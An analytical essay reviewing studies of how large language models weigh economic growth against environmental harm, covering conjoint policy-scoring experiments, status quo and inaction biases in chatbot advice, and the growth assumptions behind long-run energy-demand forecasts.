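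Kunkel and colleagues acknowledge that forcing answers into numbers without explanations may lose nuance, and that small changes in phrasing can affect the results. But their method is cheap, anyone can repeat it on a new model, and it allows a comparison with thousands of people, which no one has for chatbot essays on degrowth. To find out what the scores mean for users, researchers would have to ask the same models an open question, such as how a rich country should respond to climate change, and then give them the survey's statements on growth in a new conversation. The survey is a good shortcut if the models that agree most strongly with limits to growth also raise them most often without being asked, but otherwise it measures only how models answer surveys.

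## Models score policies that raise growth or harm the environment

A model can agree with every green statement in a survey without having to weigh the environment against anything else. Economic policy usually involves trade-offs, so Maxim Chupilkin asked models to score policies that do well on some outcomes and badly on others. The first version of his study, *Left Leaning Models* (July 2025), has the most direct evidence against a simple pro-growth default. Growth affected the scores less than any of the other six outcomes, and environmental harm affected them about five times as much as growth did. But according to the abstract of the December 2025 revision, most models strongly prefer high growth.

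The detailed figures below come from the first version. They illustrate what this kind of experiment can measure, but anyone quoting them should also mention the revision.

### How the experiment worked

Chupilkin used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers have long used to find out what buyers value in a product. Respondents rate descriptions of whole packages whose features vary independently. A regression can then estimate each feature's separate effect on the ratings, so respondents never have to state how much they care about any one feature.

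Each package combined one of five kinds of policy (fiscal stimulus, monetary policy, trade policy, taxation or regulation) with seven outcomes, each set to low or high. That makes 128 combinations per policy and 640 descriptions, or vignettes, in total. GPT-4o mini scored every vignette 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100. The repeats show how much its answers vary by chance but add no new situations, so the 64,000 scores are weaker evidence than scores for 64,000 different vignettes would be.

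For all five policies together, the regression gave:

score = constant + 2.9 × growth − 15.9 × unemployment − 14.5 × environmental harm − 14.3 × inequality − 12.7 × financial risk − 9.0 × public debt − 7.1 × inflation

Each outcome counts as 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low, so a package with high growth and high environmental harm scores about 11.5 points below one with low growth and low harm (2.94 − 14.45), if the other five outcomes are the same. The best possible package averaged 99.3 and the worst 25.9, and growth accounts for only about 3 points of that 73-point gap.

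The weights depended somewhat on the type of policy. High growth raised the score of a regulation by 5.5 points but had no significant effect on the score of a monetary policy. Environmental harm lowered scores by at least 11.5 points for every type of policy. It lowered the score of a monetary policy by 15.9 points, more than high inflation did (12.9), which is odd given that controlling inflation is the main job of most central banks.

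Chupilkin then repeated the fiscal stimulus vignettes on four other models. The table shows how many points a high level of each outcome added or removed.

| Model | Growth | Environmental harm | Inequality | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +2.2 | −11.5 | −12.5 | −17.5 |
| GPT-4o | +6.3 | −22.6 | −16.3 | −36.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.3 | −6.8 | −9.2 | −12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.6 | −10.4 | −9.9 | −41.7 |
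| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.9 | −15.4 | −17.4 | −22.6 |

All five models gave more weight to environmental harm than to growth, and only the two OpenAI models gave growth a statistically significant weight at the 5% level. Chupilkin said some people may call the overall pattern left of centre.

### Why growth may have counted for so little

According to the revised abstract, most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality over low inflation and low public debt. The findings on unemployment and inequality still hold, but growth, which previously ranked last, is now among the preferred outcomes. The abstract does not mention the environment.

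One likely reason for the original result is how the vignettes defined growth. "Low" growth was still a gain of 0.5 percentage points over the baseline, and "high" growth was a gain of 2 points, so growth always improved, while the other outcomes ranged from good to bad. The revised study also found signs of loss aversion, meaning that models penalise a loss more than they reward an equal gain. A loss-averse model's scores would vary more with the other outcomes even if it gave growth the same weight. Its scores might also have dropped sharply for a policy that shrank the economy, but the first version did not include one.

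The weights also depend on the size of the changes, and there is no obvious way to match 1.5 points of growth with a given amount of environmental harm. The value of the extra growth depends heavily on how long it lasts. An extra 1.5 points for one year makes an economy 1.5% larger than it would otherwise have been, and few economists would accept a large rise in unemployment in exchange for that. If the extra growth lasts for 20 years, the economy ends up about a third larger.

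The weight a model gives to growth seems quite sensitive to how a study is set up, so I would not base a general claim about AI and growth on either version alone.

### Growth as an end and growth as a means

Many people want growth mainly because they expect it to bring benefits such as jobs and tax revenue. Chupilkin varied unemployment, public debt and inequality separately, so his figure for growth leaves out most of these benefits. It measures how much weight a model gives to growth when the effects on jobs, debt and inequality are already stated.

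This is a general limitation of the method. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, point out that conjoint experiments recover controlled effects, which hold the other features fixed. Researchers may be more interested in the total effect, which includes what one feature leads people to believe about the others. For growth, a simple version would be:

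total weight = direct weight + sum of (change in the chance of each other outcome × weight of that outcome)

Suppose a model assumes that high growth makes high unemployment 18 percentage points less likely. With the pooled weights above, this adds 0.18 × 15.9, or about 2.9 points, to the value of growth, doubling it. If the model also assumes that high growth makes high environmental harm 20 percentage points more likely, that subtracts about 2.9 points. Whether a model favours growth in ordinary advice could therefore depend more on these assumptions than on the direct weight on growth. The experiment removed their influence by stating every outcome.

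Giving growth a small direct weight is also compatible with all the main positions in the debate. Supporters of agrowth would set the weight at zero. Much of the degrowth objection to growth disappears when environmental harm is held fixed. A supporter of green growth would reject the package with high growth and high harm. A mainstream economist would probably give growth some weight even with jobs and debt held fixed, because higher incomes are worth having, but perhaps not much for a difference of 1.5 points.

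So the first version is fairly good evidence that five older models did not put GDP above everything else, but poor evidence that they were sceptical of growth.

### What a better experiment would vary

The most useful change would be to omit some outcomes from some of the vignettes. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes a design in which researchers randomly give or withhold information about the variables through which an effect might run. Here, some vignettes would state only the growth rate, and others would also state unemployment, debt and inequality. If high growth added 15 points to a policy's score in the first group and 3 in the second, the model would probably be assuming that growth brings jobs and sound public finances. But a model might also value growth more when unemployment is high, so the gap would not measure only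 that assumption.

Researchers could leave environmental harm out of the vignette in the same way. If a model then lowered its score for high growth, the change would apparently reflect an assumption that growth does damage, while a higher score might reflect an assumption that technology will deal with the damage. Such a vignette would also be closer to ordinary use, since people who ask an assistant about a policy rarely list seven outcomes.

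The growth rates should range from a contraction to a strong expansion, with a stated duration. The vignettes should also specify whether the country is rich or poor, because the dispute is mainly about rich countries. Asking for a short explanation with each score would help too, since Chupilkin's models returned only numbers, which have the same drawbacks as the forced-choice answers in the German survey.

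The experiment also needs a human comparison group to show whether a weight of 2.9 is low for an economist or for a member of the public. Existing surveys are a poor substitute because they often combine growth with its effects. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reproduces a question from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, that contrasts protecting the environment with "Economic growth and creating jobs". People who choose the second option may care only about the jobs.

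### Later studies with a human comparison

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind on other subjects. Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Omar Abdel Haq and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The stories differed in income, lifespan and working conditions, among other things. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and its choices gave several features about the same weight as people's choices did. The model may have predicted better because its choices were close to an average, while any one person has quirks that others don't share.

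Models did much worse with real policies. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models chose between pairs drawn from 90 Chilean policy proposals. They matched people's choices 51–61% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple prediction based on each proposal's popularity did better. The two studies differ in country and subject, but together they suggest that a model can weigh personal income much as people do and still predict poorly which policies people want.

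The largest comparison of models with economists gives little support to the idea that models lean left on economic policy. Gürdal and Torul (*Silicon Experts*, 2026) put 885 propositions to 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the answers with 45,983 responses from panels of prominent academic economists. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time, and did so less often where the economists disagreed.

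Gürdal and Torul also checked which economists the models agreed with on the same question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, both known for market-oriented views, than to match economists outside the named groups. It was 1.9 points more likely to match economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, who tend to favour more intervention. Ten of the 15 models agreed more with the market-oriented group than with the interventionist one, though GPT-5.2 showed essentially no difference.

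The models' written reasons leaned the other way. On questions where the two traditions clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to those of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whom Gürdal and Torul use to represent the interventionist side, than to those of the Hoover economist John Cochrane. This result is weaker because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasons attributed to both economists.

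Even if a model matched this panel perfectly, we would learn little about its views on growth and limits. The panelists are leading economists from universities such as Harvard, Chicago and Stanford, so the comparison shows where a model's views fall within mainstream economics. Only 38 of the 885 propositions were about environmental and resource economics.

The study does give a reason to treat Chupilkin's five models as closer to one opinion than to five. He was struck by how consistent they were, and thought the consistency might reflect something deeper than the quirks of one product. But Gürdal and Torul found that two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists, and that models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one.

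### Budgets and beliefs about what policies do

Dividing a fixed budget forces a model to choose between policies, whereas scoring them out of 100 lets it give two good policies 90 each. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide a national social budget for Spain and Germany among 12 areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% in Spain and 14% in Germany, while European countries spend 40–45% of their social budgets on them. The models gave housing about four times its real share and employment about twice its real share.

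Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán interpret this as an implicit social policy that all four models share. Some of it may be a tendency to divide money evenly. An equal split among 12 areas would give each 8.3%, and GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain. An even split clearly doesn't explain Claude's budget, which gave pensions 26% there. Some of the pattern may also arise because the real budgets don't have to cover all 12 areas, which include education and justice, and because the prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries.

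A model's policy advice depends as much on its assumptions about what a policy does as on how it weighs the results. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on effects that economists had measured and published in leading journals. It focused on cases where supporters of intervention and supporters of markets would expect different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation. GPT-4o mini, which produced most of Chupilkin's data, had one of the largest gaps. It was correct in 65.5% of those cases, compared with 48.2% of cases where the evidence favoured the market view.

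Ideology may not fully explain the gap. The evidence favoured the interventionist side in 58% of the cases, so a model that guessed the more common direction when unsure would also show a gap. The gap has also narrowed or reversed in some newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points more accurate when the evidence favoured markets, and Gemini 3 Flash was about equally accurate either way.

The gap ranged from 20 points in health care to 1 point in trade. Lee and colleagues put economic growth and the environment in a leftover category and did not report separate figures for either.

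## The same policy described as existing and as new

A political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to stop while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the rule. In a second version of the question, the rule is already in force and the staffer is thinking of repealing it. The same chatbot now advises keeping the rule, although its effects on birds and emissions are the same.

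In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested 2,400 pairs of questions like this. Status quo bias means favouring an option because it is already in place. Most governments already pursue growth, so an assistant with this bias could defend growth without having any preference for it.

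### How the experiment worked

The researchers started from 24 scenarios, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news report on the study. The scenarios combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. The team set the size of the trade-off to every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and described each plan once as new and once as existing:

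24 scenarios × 100 trade-offs × 2 framings = 4,800 prompts

Six chatbots answered all of them, producing 28,800 responses. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The chatbots recommended proceeding about 70% of the time when the plan was described as existing and about 34% when it was described as new. So in at least 36% of the pairs, a chatbot endorsed a measure as an existing policy but not as a proposal. A chatbot that only compared costs with benefits would accept the turbine rule up to the same cost in both cases.

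Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. This makes the result more current than most evidence on chatbots and the environment, but it covers only four topics, none of which is growth.

### Why the study reports 7.5

The study's most striking number is an odds ratio of 7.5. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. From the rounded percentages:

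odds of "proceed" for existing plans = 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33

odds of "proceed" for new plans = 0.34 ÷ 0.66 = 0.52

odds ratio = 2.33 ÷ 0.52 = about 4.5

The larger figure probably comes from a regression that compares answers to questions with the same topic and size of trade-off. Averaging over questions that differ a lot moves an odds ratio closer to 1. For example, suppose calling the plan "existing" raises the share of "proceed" answers from 57% to 91% for half the questions and from 11% to 48% for the other half. The odds ratio is about 7.5 in each half, but the averages across both halves, 34% and about 70%, give an odds ratio of only about 4.5.

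Differences between chatbots are too small to explain much of this gap. If the 6.2% is on the usual scale for such regressions, those differences would only reduce 7.5 to about 7. Most of the gap would have to come from the topics and the trade-offs, which is plausible because a rule that reduces the emissions savings by 1% is much easier to defend than one that eliminates them.

The unclear answers could also have contributed. If 16% of answers were unclear under both framings, and the researchers counted them in the percentages but not in the odds, the odds ratio would be (70 ÷ 14) ÷ (34 ÷ 50), or about 7.4.

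The chatbots backed existing plans about twice as often as new ones, as the University of Waterloo said in its own announcement. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes the models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing it. Whichever explanation is right, 7.5 is not a ratio of probabilities, because 7.5 times 34% would be 255%.

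DeWeerdt's title also goes further than the turbine example supports. By rejecting the new pause, the chatbot protected emissions savings at the expense of birds. Wynes and his colleagues argue that favouring the status quo harms the climate because the status quo produces high emissions. That is reasonable in general, but the same preference would also protect an existing carbon tax.

### Recipes, heating and cars

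The team also asked about everyday choices, but saw no strong sign of status quo bias in the answers on recipes or home heating. About 40% of the recipes the chatbots suggested were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of their home heating recommendations were heat pumps. The recipes in particular are hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots simply recommend what most people already do.

The result for cars was in between. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a simulated user whose old car was electric, a finding the researchers call tentative. The difference may not be a bias, since someone who already drives an electric car is more likely to have a charger at home.

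Chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where these cars dominate new sales, than to users in Canada. But in both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This looks more like a preference for a past status quo than for the current one, possibly because training text covers many years when electric cars were rarer. The same lag could affect answers about growth, because much of the research on how countries could manage without growth is recent.

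The bias may have been clearest in the policy questions because those prompts stated what was already in place, which a request for a recipe usually doesn't. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models chose among four ways of dividing funds that gave different shares to car safety. All five models favoured whichever allocation the prompt presented as the status quo, though one did so less strongly. If the bias depends on the prompt stating a status quo, it should affect "Should our government drop its growth target?" more than "Can economies keep growing?"

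### Favouring inaction and favouring "no"

Keeping a rule usually means doing nothing, so the turbine example could reflect either status quo bias or omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less harshly than equal harm caused by action.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favoured inaction more than people did. Four models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that the models were more likely than people to recommend leaving things as they were in a dilemma about whether to legalise a controversial practice that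 would benefit public health.

In the group problems, which included saving water in a drought, the models were also more altruistic than people. An assistant could therefore advise people to consume less while opposing a policy that would make a whole country do so. Similarly, the characters in ChatGPT's climate stories saved water while their economic system stayed the same.

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot strongly favoured inaction. The version with only pre-training did not, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that a default in favour of growth needn't come from a lot of pro-growth text in the training data. If the people who rate answers during post-training prefer cautious advice, the model could learn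 to advise against any large change, including an end to growth.

The same study found that models tend to answer "no", which makes the turbine example harder to interpret. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether the person should stay on the call. People did not show this pattern.

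In the turbine example, the advice is "no" both to introducing the rule and to repealing it. A chatbot that said "no" to everything would therefore seem to prefer the status quo. But the University of Waterloo describes the 70% as the share of existing plans to which models said "yes". Where the prompt asked whether to continue a plan rather than repeal it, that is evidence against this explanation.

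The tendency to say "no" may have little to do with morality. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" is typically a word, a verdict and the last option listed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgements. When Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas for a second experiment, with 474 new participants, the models still favoured inaction.

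### What this could explain about growth

If the bias extends to economic policy, an assistant would tend to defend growth wherever growth is current policy. It would probably also resist degrowth more than green growth, since degrowth would require more change. That would be consistent with the incremental solutions that van der Ven's team found in chatbots' answers.

All of this is an inference from experiments on other subjects, but researchers could test it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that separates liking an option from liking the status quo by presenting the same two options twice and swapping which one is already in place. The table applies this method to a country's GDP growth target and shows how five imaginary assistants, each with a single tendency, would answer.

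| The assistant's tendency | The country has a target. Drop it? | The country has a target. Keep it? | The country has no target. Adopt one? | The target is about to expire. Renew it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours growth targets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposes growth targets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Favours what is in place | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Favours inaction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tends to say "no" | No | No | No | No |

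The first question is closest to what people ask, and four of the five assistants give the same answer to it. An assistant that advises against abandoning growth may therefore have no preference for growth. Together, the four questions distinguish all five tendencies. A real model would probably have a mixture of them, so researchers would need to compare how often it gave each answer.

The difference between status quo bias and inaction bias would matter in a recession. An assistant biased towards preserving existing growth might recommend government spending to restore it, while one biased towards inaction might advise waiting.

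### When caution about change is reasonable

Some preference for existing policy is sensible. An existing rule has a track record, people have made plans around it, and repealing it creates problems of its own. The user may also have left out good reasons for the rule. Wynes himself says favouring the status quo might be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice.

These reasons should matter most in close cases. A small downside to changing a policy should decide the answer when the arguments are nearly balanced, but not when one side is clearly stronger. Researchers can check this using the trade-offs from 1% to 100%. A framing effect could be ordinary prudence if it appears only near a chatbot's cut-off, but it would be much harder to defend if it appears across the whole range.

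In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check, the reversal test. Someone who opposes a change in one direction should consider the opposite change. If they oppose that too, they should explain why the current level is about right. An assistant that advises a rich country against aiming for slower growth could consider whether it would also advise against aiming for faster growth and, if so, why the present rate is about right.

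Reducing the bias would not necessarily make the advice good. A chatbot that always recommended proceeding would treat new and existing policies identically, but it would recommend keeping turbines idle even if idling them cancelled all the emissions they save. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the broader point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

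People have the same bias, which affects the evidence an assistant might cite. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), Andersson, Timmons and colleagues showed a large, nationally representative sample a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. People rated the layout lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it was already in place. This difference in wording affected ratings more than whether people cycled or regularly drove. No rich country has adopted degrowth, so surveys about it may understate how favorably people would see it once it was in place, though they can still be a good guide to whether people would vote for it.

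Caution doesn't clearly favour either side of the debate over growth. Since no rich country has deliberately given up growth, it is reasonable to want strong evidence before recommending that one do so. But continuing current policy also changes the environment, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere as long as emissions continue. An assistant that treats current policy as the safe choice assumes that the environment will stay stable enough for that policy to keep working.

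Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. They could also ask the original question again as if the policy were already in place, and see whether the advice changes.

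## A request for a forecast of energy demand

A planner who asks an assistant for an energy forecast hasn't asked whether growth is a good thing, but the assistant needs a growth rate to do the calculation. In this constructed example, an official in a rich country asks for a projection of national energy demand from 2026 to 2050 and doesn't mention GDP. The simplest method applies two rates every year:

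next year's demand = this year's demand × (1 + GDP growth) × (1 − fall in energy intensity)

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of GDP. The table shows how demand in 2050 would compare with demand in 2026.

| GDP growth per year | Intensity falls 1% a year | Intensity falls 2% a year | Intensity falls 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% higher | 25% higher | 2% lower |
| 2% | 26% higher | about level | 23% lower |
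| 1% | about level | 22% lower | 39% lower |
| 0% | 21% lower | 38% lower | 52% lower |

With energy intensity falling by 2% a year, the country could need a quarter more energy or more than a third less, depending on the growth rate. A percentage point of growth matters about as much as a percentage point of efficiency. An assistant that doesn't state its growth rate therefore leaves half of the calculation out of its answer.

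The middle column is realistic for at least one rich country. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, US energy use fell by 0.1% a year between 2000 and 2025 while GDP grew by 2.2%, so energy intensity fell by slightly more than 2% a year.

### Where the growth rate comes from

In that outlook's main case, the US economy grows by 1.7% a year to 2050, with alternatives of 1.2% and 2.2%. It has no case with zero growth, partly because the Energy Information Administration (EIA) takes its economic projections from the data company S&P Global, which supplies only three. The EIA plans to model much higher and lower rates in future. It also warns that its main case is not the most likely one, so an assistant would be wrong to quote 1.7% as the official prediction of US growth.

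The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose scenarios governments and companies use worldwide, takes its economic growth rates to 2030 from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) puts world economic growth at 3% a year until then and at an average of 2.6% a year from 2024 to 2050, which would nearly double the size of the economy. All the scenarios use the same growth rates, including the one that reaches net zero emissions by 2050. This makes it easier to compare energy policies, but the scenarios don't show how much growth itself adds to demand. The IEA states in *Context and scenario design* that none of the scenarios is a forecast.

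These are world averages, which include fast-growing poorer countries. If the assistant used 2.6% for the official's country, with intensity falling by 2% a year, it would project a 14% rise in demand. With the 1.7% that the EIA uses for the US, it would project an 8% fall.

Climate researchers mostly use the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how the world might develop this century, each with its own projections of population and GDP. In *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, Dellink describes a method for projecting GDP in more than 175 countries in which poorer countries gradually catch up with richer ones. The latest update starts from IMF and OECD forecasts up to 2028 (Dellink, 2024, presentation). An assistant that checks the IEA's growth rate against the SSPs is therefore not making a fully independent comparison, because both rely partly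 on IMF forecasts.

Slameršak, Kallis and colleagues (2024), in *Post-growth: A viable path to limiting global warming to 1.5°C*, compared 33 SSP scenarios of ambitious climate policy with what happened. The scenarios had GDP per person growing by 3.1–3.2% a year between 2010 and 2020, about two percentage points too fast. For high-income countries the error was 1.3 points. The scenarios also had energy intensity falling by 2.5% a year, but it actually fell by 1.2% a year between 2007 and 2022. These two errors partly cancel out in a projection of energy demand, so a scenario can get demand roughly right even when both assumptions are wrong. The error on energy intensity is easier to excuse, because governments never adopted the policies that the scenarios described.

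### Scenarios without growth

None of the 222 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C had a shrinking world economy. Keyßer and Lenzen (2021), in *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, built 18 scenarios to see what difference a shrinking economy would make. They designed all 18 to stay within 580 billion tonnes of CO2, which was then the budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

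In the main degrowth scenario, world GDP shrinks by about 0.5% a year from 2020 to 2040, and renewable energy has to expand 25-fold by 2050. In a scenario based on the IPCC median, GDP grows by 2.3% a year and renewables have to expand 52-fold. The degrowth scenario needs about half the expansion of renewables, while both scenarios rely on capturing or removing almost the same amount of CO2 (143 and 144 billion tonnes).

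The shrinking GDP depends on the assumption that energy and GDP keep their historical relationship. Keyßer and Lenzen took their energy path from an existing scenario called Low Energy Demand, then used that assumption to calculate the GDP it would support. The original scenario combines much the same energy path with GDP growth of about 2.4% a year, almost three percentage points higher. That growth would require GDP to decouple from energy use more than three times as fast as it has in the past. This is a good reason to doubt the higher growth rate, but faster decoupling may still be possible.

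Keyßer and Lenzen rate the degrowth scenarios as the least technically risky but expect tremendous political barriers. Their model leaves out money and does not calculate whether the smaller economy could meet everyone's needs.

Later studies use more detailed models or milder assumptions. Researchers have tried post-growth scenarios in MESSAGEix, an established model used for climate scenarios. In *Prosperity within limits* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, GDP per person reaches €60,000 in all countries by 2100 and grows by only 0–0.5% a year in today's richest regions. With that growth rate, a stable population and energy intensity falling by 2% a year, energy demand in the official's country would be 31–38% lower by 2050.

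### What a post-growth model must contain

A recession and a planned reduction can have the same GDP path, so a model that tracks only GDP and energy can't distinguish them. In a recession, firms cut whatever is no longer profitable, people lose their jobs, and investment in clean energy may stop. Post-growth researchers propose a planned reduction in which the government would limit resource use, shorten working hours to share out the work, and guarantee basic services.

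The difference also affects the forecast. If a recession slowed the replacement of old boilers and cars enough that energy intensity fell by 1% a year instead of 2%, zero growth would lower demand by 21% rather than 38%.

Van Eynde, Dillman and colleagues (2026), in *What is required for a post-growth model?*, argue that a model must evaluate each scenario on environmental sustainability, social equity and human wellbeing. To do this, it has to divide households into groups, since an average can hide falling incomes among the poor, and track whether people can afford essentials and how they spend their time. It must also represent energy and materials in physical units and let environmental damage feed back into the economy. The model should calculate GDP from these relationships, whereas the IEA's scenarios and the table above take it as given.

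The framework comes from the post-growth literature and a survey of people who build such models, which 38 of 209 answered. It requires models to include limits to technological change and decoupling. A modeller who sets those limits too tightly rules out green growth before running the simulation. Solow made a similar complaint about World3. Van Eynde and colleagues also want the same models to simulate growth scenarios, but the comparison will be fair only if modellers base the limits on evidence.

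### The case for using the likeliest rate

The official could reasonably object that a forecast should use the most likely growth rate, regardless of which rate anyone prefers. If planners assume zero growth because they favour it and the economy then grows by 2% a year, the country may run short of power. No rich country has deliberately given up growth, so an assistant that treated zero growth as just as likely as 1.5% would mislead the official.

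This is a good argument for leaving zero growth out of the central forecast, but it doesn't justify using the customary rate. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares two decades of outlooks with actual US energy use, which stayed roughly flat while the outlooks projected increases. This was partly because the economy grew more slowly after the 2008 financial crisis than the outlooks had assumed, and partly because they assumed no new laws, which have generally made energy use more efficient.

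Slameršak and colleagues calculate that if the trend of 2007–2022 continued, GDP per person in high-income countries would grow by about 1% a year. The IMF expects faster growth, and the years after 2008 may prove unusual. Welch (2024) argues that all five baseline SSP scenarios would be highly implausible under historical time-series analysis. The likeliest growth rate is a disputed factual question, separate from whether growth is good. In the official's forecast, energy demand would fall by a fifth with 1% growth and stay level with 2%.

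Forecasts can also influence what happens. A government that expects high demand may build more power stations, which makes high demand easier to sustain. Keyßer and Lenzen see a similar loop in research. If modellers dismiss degrowth as infeasible and never study it, it stays out of public debate and looks even less feasible. That is a reason to model degrowth as an alternative, though not to call it likely.

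### Whether energy limits growth

The calculation so far derives energy demand from GDP. Many ecological economists think that cheap energy is also a cause of growth. If they are right, a planner can't choose a growth rate first and look for the energy afterwards.

Mainstream models often give energy a weight equal to its share of total costs, which is usually small. In the production formula Solow used, a weight of 0.05 means that halving energy use lowers output by 3.4% if nothing else changes. With a weight of 0.5, output falls by 29%. Some ecological economists estimate weights far above the cost share. Keyßer and Lenzen cite research in which much of the growth economists usually credit to technology closely follows useful energy, the energy left after conversion losses.

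A close historical relationship between energy use and GDP doesn't establish which caused the other. *An energy-based macroeconomic model validated by global historical series since 1820* (2020) links world GDP to energy use over two centuries, yet in one of its illustrative scenarios, energy use levels off in 2040 while innovation keeps GDP growing.

A second argument concerns energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy needed to obtain it. The share left over for the rest of the economy is:

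net share = 1 − 1 ÷ EROI

An EROI of 20 leaves 95% of the energy produced for other uses, an EROI of 10 leaves 90%, 5 leaves 80%, and 2 leaves half, so a decline matters much more when the EROI is already low. Keyßer and Lenzen expect the EROI of the whole energy system to fall during the shift to renewables and to stay below that of today's fossil system, which would probably slow growth. They acknowledge that published values for renewables vary widely and that researchers expect them to improve.

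Most of the models behind IPCC scenarios place no limit on energy supply, according to *MEDEAS-World model calibration for the study of the energy transition* (2019). The MEDEAS model lets scarcity reduce GDP, but its results are sensitive to the growth rates its users choose for GDP and renewables.

The mainstream reply is that people substitute one energy source for another, and the substitutes keep getting cheaper. The EIA found that US wind and solar generation grew faster than it had projected, partly because costs fell quickly. Battery packs now cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010. Panels and batteries would be hard to sell so cheaply if they took nearly as much energy to make as they delivered, although subsidies and cheap coal power can hide some of the cost.

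This year's oil shock tests the price argument. Evans (2026), in *‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, reports the IEA's finding that many countries are now electrifying to make their energy supply more secure. Scarcity seems to speed up substitution, as Solow would have predicted, but that doesn't mean substitution is painless or can keep pace with any rate of growth.

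Electrification also reduces the energy needed for a given service, because an electric motor wastes much less than a petrol engine. Energy intensity could therefore fall faster than in the past for some decades, even if ecological economists are right about useful energy.

### What the assistant should do

There seems to be no published test of the growth rates that models use in long-run energy forecasts. The closest work, *Fake Date Tests* (2026), gave models recent US economic data and asked for short-term forecasts of GDP growth, sometimes with a false date attached. On some dates the forecasts changed considerably, which suggests that they relied partly on memorized outcomes, and no such outcomes exist for 2050. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models leaned towards optimism when judging probabilities, and the other two, both from Anthropic, leaned towards pessimism. Optimism might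 lead to high growth rates if models treat growth as good news, but the benchmark did not test growth rates.

Researchers could easily test this by asking a model for the official's forecast without supplying a growth rate, then recording whether it states one. If it doesn't, they can calculate the rate from its answer. For example, a 14% rise in energy demand with intensity falling by 2% a year implies economic growth of 2.6% a year.

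When the official asks, the assistant should state the growth rate it used, its source, and whether it describes the whole economy or GDP per person. It should also specify the kind of energy, since electricity demand can rise while total energy use falls. If it assumed 1.5% growth and a 2% fall in intensity, it would report that demand falls by about 12%. It would add that demand would fall by 22% with 1% growth and stay almost unchanged with 2% growth.

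The assistant should put zero growth in a separate calculation, labelled as a policy choice or a stress test, and treat a target for energy use the same way. To cut demand by 30% by 2050, the government would need energy intensity to fall by 2.9% a year with economic growth of 1.5% a year, or by 1.5% a year with no growth.

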